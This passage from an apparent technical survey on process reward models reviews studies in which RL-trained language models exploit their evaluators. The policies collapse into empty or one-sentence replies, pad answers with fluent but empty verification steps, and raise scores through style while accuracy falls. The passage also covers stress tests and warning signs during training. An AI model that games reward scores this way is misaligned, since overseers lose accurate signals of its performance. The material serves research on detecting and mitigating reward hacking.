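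Bootstrapping also spreads the mistake to earlier steps. The table shows a consistent evaluator's score for the question as the policy learns to make the move more often.

| How often the policy makes the move | Consistent score at the question | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.545 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 |

The evaluator satisfies the Bellman equation at every unfinished prefix except the last, and it predicts steady improvement while accuracy falls to zero. In a longer solution, bootstrapping would also raise the scores of earlier steps that tend to lead to the wrong move, so the policy would be rewarded for those steps too.

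This kind of error is likely in text because a persuasive passage stays in the prefix for the rest of the solution, so it can raise every later score as well. A robot, by contrast, leaves a misjudged position behind, and the value model scores the next position separately.

Fujimoto and colleagues found a related weakness in standard control tasks. They trained value functions on a million transitions from the policy under evaluation. Directly minimizing the squared TD error, with gradients through both predictions, gave the lowest Bellman error, and Monte Carlo training gave the highest. The value errors did not follow this order, and the direct method's values were less accurate than those of an iterative method that holds the later prediction fixed. On data from a different policy, the direct method reached a Bellman error near zero while its value errors remained large. These results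 favor fixed targets, but they show that a low Bellman error is weak evidence of accurate values once the policy has moved away from the data.

Consistency training is therefore most likely to help when later reasoning exposes an error before the answer and the training data include verified outcomes from the current policy. It may have no effect, or do harm, when later scores share the error and the data are old or lack outcomes.

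### Two public PRMs as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a policy trains on a PRM's score alone. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 problems and tracked both the score and the true accuracy. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the probability of success, and the reward was the last step's score. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest step score. They mention no consistency constraint for either PRM's training.

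| PRM | Reward during training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so a model that scores step correctness should rate it highly. The mistake was using that score to reward a response with no answer. A value model consistent with the verifier's outcomes would have given the sentence roughly the same value as the question alone, which was the policy's chance of solving it, a few percent at most. In this case, it would have helped to predict success instead of correctness, or to give no reward to responses without an answer.

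When trained with the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To measure how much of the score gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

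Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. But accuracy stayed close to zero during training, so this content isn't necessarily better reasoning. It could include structure that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the order of the steps or the amount of algebra.

A test on ordinary solutions would have given little warning that a policy could exploit the PRM. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased existing solutions that no policy had optimized, the scores from a larger Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters fell by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used PRMs of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that a policy can find stylistic weaknesses that rarely appear in random samples of text. They also attacked the PRMs directly with optimized strings of tokens, and the Qwen PRM resisted these attacks even though it failed quickly in training.

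This setup favored exploitation. A policy that solves almost no AIME problems has few correct solutions to learn from, so exploiting the PRM's errors was a much easier way to raise the score than reasoning correctly. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, few enough for the policy to learn tricks specific to each one. The runs show that a policy can learn to exploit a PRM's weaknesses through ordinary training, without any deliberate attack, but they don't show how quickly this would happen with a stronger policy on easier problems.

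### The same solutions with different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of training targets because it compares two PRMs trained from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human labels for the first wrong step, while the unsupervised one learned from probabilities assigned by the language model. For each possible position of the first error, the researchers inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks into a solution and measured the probability of those marks under the language model. They then trained the PRM to prefer the positions whose marks were most probable. They scored about 13 solutions together so that earlier ones could serve as examples for later ones.

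Both PRMs score the correctness of each step, with no constraint linking one step's score to the next. Each PRM then served as the reward for training three policies with PURE, which credits a solution by its worst step. The researchers ran each combination of PRM and policy three times, for up to 532 updates.

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around update 30 into empty or nearly empty replies | Collapsed around update 100 into a single sensible opening step |
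| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed before update 50 | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred updates | No collapse |

In the published examples, the unsupervised PRM scored the opening step, which was the only step in each response, between 0.94 and 0.99. These steps were correct, but the solution was missing, as with the Qwen PRM in Tiwari and colleagues' study.

Best-of-8 selection would not have predicted the difference between the two PRMs. When each PRM chose among eight finished solutions, accuracy averaged over three benchmarks was 60.0% with the supervised PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. The supervised PRM failed on responses that the starting policy almost never generates, so eight samples from that policy would rarely include one.

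The supervised PRM was also a useful reward before the collapse. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the policy trained with it averaged 45.8% at the last checkpoint before the collapse, compared with 47.3% with the unsupervised PRM and 43.2% with the verifier alone. This comparison favors the supervised PRM, because the researchers knew when the collapse happened and could choose a checkpoint from before it.

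To find out why the unsupervised PRM lasted longer, the researchers trained a third PRM with the supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy no longer gave empty replies, but it wrote its whole solution as one long step, which the researchers also count as reward hacking. However, their example reaches the correct answer, and they don't report the accuracy of this run, so this may not be exploitation in the sense of score and accuracy diverging. The result still suggests that the labels mattered more than the training procedure.

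Adding verifier rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the supervised PRM's failures on any of the three policies. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the collapse came earlier with these rewards than without them.

### Success that peaks and falls

The PRMs in the studies above were trained on judgments of individual steps or on targets that weren't fully described. Choudhury instead trained a value model to predict the policy's own chance of success. He ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy 10,000 times on ALFWorld's household tasks and set the target for each action to the average outcome of all runs that had taken that action in the same situation. These Monte Carlo targets involved no bootstrapping.

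He then trained the policy to increase the value model's score, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that had produced the data. After 400 training steps, success began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the score on validation tasks kept rising. Scoring held-out tasks with the same value model therefore doesn't reveal the decline, because the model's errors carry over to the new tasks.

Choudhury also trained several value models on separate parts of the data, hoping that their scores would diverge once the policy began to exploit one of them. Instead, all the scores rose together. If the exploited errors had come from chance differences in each model's training data, the scores should have diverged. Their agreement suggests that the models share the same errors or that some situations were missing from all the data, since every model was trained on runs of the same policy.

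In each of three rounds of the main experiment, Choudhury collected 10,000 new runs from the latest policy, trained a new value model on them, and then trained the policy further. Success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. It levelled off within each round, which he attributes to the policy exploiting the value model beyond its training data, but rose again with the next round's value model. These gains came from fresh outcomes alone, so they support only half of the argument for consistency. Final failures do correct earlier scores after retraining, but this doesn't require bootstrapping.

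### What a passed stress test certifies

A developer might prefer to find an evaluator's weaknesses before training a policy. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, start from a correct solution and search for edits that make its answer wrong but raise the PRM's score. Because a search for the single worst edit tends to return many versions of the same edit, they sort edits into 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five sizes, and keep the most harmful edit in each cell.

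On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the most successful trick was to add fluent but empty verification steps after a wrong answer. If the solution's score is the average of its step scores, high-scoring padding offsets low scores. For example, adding four steps that average 0.94 to four that average 0.70 raises the solution's score from 0.70 to 0.82. On 107 grade-school problems, the search found 44 such edits, which affected 17% of the problems and raised the score by up to 0.294. When the solution's score was its lowest step score, the search found only one such edit. The results of a stress test therefore depend on both the PRM and the rule that combines its scores.

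An evaluator may still be far from safe after a developer has tested and repaired nearly all the cells. Shihab and Afrin tested this in a simulation with 576 cells, where they knew the severity of the worst error in each. They scaled the severities so that the largest was 1, and repairing a cell reduced its severity to 0.017.

| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining error |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
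| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |

At 96%, the average severity over all cells is at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.616 = 0.041. The worst remaining error matters more than this average, because training moves the policy towards whatever earns the most reward. A low average would be reassuring if the policy wrote solutions at random.

Shihab and Afrin prove that no limit on the worst error follows from the share of cells alone. A limit requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from a tested one. If every attack lies within distance r of a tested attack, the tested errors are at most ε, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the worst error is at most

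ε + L · r

For the Qwen PRM, their illustrative figures give 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48 until they have tested all 25 cells. They don't call this a guarantee, because they estimated L only from observed attacks, and 25 cells don't cover everything a language model can write. Two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning.

Shihab and Afrin only partly repaired the PRM by fine-tuning it on the attacks they had found. When they attacked it again on 54 other problems, the number of vulnerable problems fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, and the largest gain in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Fine-tuning on attacks drawn at random worked as well as fine-tuning on those from the sorted search. The repaired PRM ranked solutions better, but its Brier score worsened from 0.342 to as much as 0.385, which would matter to a developer who reads the PRM's scores as probabilities.

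Passing the test thus means only that the search found no serious error among the edits it tried on a particular set of problems. The test doesn't cover new solutions written by a policy, and Shihab and Afrin didn't train a policy against the repaired PRM or test any evaluator trained on TD targets.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to test whether consistency training itself makes an evaluator harder to exploit. TDRM reports mixed final accuracies for its runs with the PRM alone, but it doesn't report how score and accuracy diverged during training.

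In the closest experiment, Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared conditional reward modeling (CRM) with PQM and other reward models trained on the same data. Accuracy fell when PQM supplied the only reward, but when CRM did, the policy performed about as well as one trained on the verifier's rewards.

CRM isn't Bellman consistent, since its score can never rise. Two other features could explain its robustness. Each step's reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive and extra steps can't increase the total. CRM's training also ties the score of a finished solution to its outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the step rewards from the shaping theorem. Without a verifier, however, the total reward is the logarithm of CRM's own final score, and a policy could still raise that score with a wrong answer.

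A controlled test would change only the training target. The developer would sample solutions from the starting policy, check their answers, and train two value models from the same base model, with the same loss and number of updates. One would use λ = 1. The other could use λ = 0.8, which gives the outcome a weight of 13% in the target for the first of ten steps. Both would use the verified outcome as the target at the end of each solution.

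The developer would then train the same starting policy with rewards from each value model, using the same reward rule and the same weight on the verifier. That weight should be zero in one set of runs, because a strong verifier reward could hide the difference between the value models. In these runs, the value model must also supply the final score, because exact shaping with a verified ending would leave the policy little to exploit. If TD training narrows the range of scores, the developer should rescale both models' scores to the same spread before adding any verifier reward. Otherwise the TD-trained model would have less influence on the policy and would look safer for that reason alone.

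The main result would be a plot of the gap between average final score and accuracy against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Plotting the gap against the number of updates could mislead, because one policy may change faster than the other. Suppose that after 200 updates the gap is 0.05 with one value model and 0.15 with the other, but the first policy has a KL divergence of 2 and the second has a KL divergence of 10. The first gap may be smaller only because that policy has changed less, and it could exceed 0.15 by the time the policy's KL divergence reaches 10.

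The problems should be of medium difficulty so that accuracy can rise or fall, and using 1,000 held-out problems would keep the standard error of accuracy below 1.6 points. Each condition needs several runs because the time of collapse can vary between them. The developer should also check both value models' predictions against completions sampled from the starting policy. If the TD-trained model is more accurate there, a smaller gap later might come from that accuracy rather than from consistency.

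If Bellman consistency protects against exploitation, the TD-trained model's gap should be smaller than the other model's at the same KL distance. If successive prefixes share the exploited errors, the two gaps should be similar, or the TD-trained model's should be larger. A second stage could retrain both models on the same fresh solutions, with verified outcomes for only a tenth of them. The theoretical argument for bootstrapping is strongest in this stage, because bootstrapping can also learn from the solutions without verified outcomes.

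### Warning signs and responses during a run

Measuring verified accuracy on held-out problems remains the most reliable way to detect exploitation. If checking answers takes a lot of work, testing a few hundred problems every 20 or so updates can still reveal a large divergence between the value model's estimates and verified accuracy.

Other signs of exploitation can be tracked without a verifier. In the runs with the supervised PRM, response length fell sharply while the KL divergence and the score jumped. These changes are easy to track, but they appear when the collapse is already under way, and a policy that learns to write elaborate nonsense may never shorten its responses. The share of responses without a final answer and the number of steps per response are just as easy to record. The developer can also rephrase a sample of recent solutions and score them again. If rephrasing lowers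 the score by a growing amount as training continues, this suggests that the policy is relying on style. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction of the policy's updates turns sharply in runs with reward hacking but stays steady in runs without it.

Stopping when verified accuracy falls is most useful if the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. The experiments with the supervised PRM saved the policy every 50 updates, and some runs collapsed before the first save.

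The developer can then continue training with less weight on the evaluator. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent learned to keep gathering evidence without committing to a final result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. The researchers chose this schedule after seeing when the first run went wrong, so on a new task the reduction should depend on measured accuracy rather than a fixed update number.

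If the evaluator must stay part of the reward, it needs new training data from the current policy, including solutions it scored too highly and their verified outcomes. Choudhury retrained the evaluator this way in rounds. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, which trains the policy and the reward model together for the same reason. Retraining on the policy's new solutions without checking any answers would be a mistake, because a bootstrapped evaluator would learn from the same inflated scores the policy has been exploiting.
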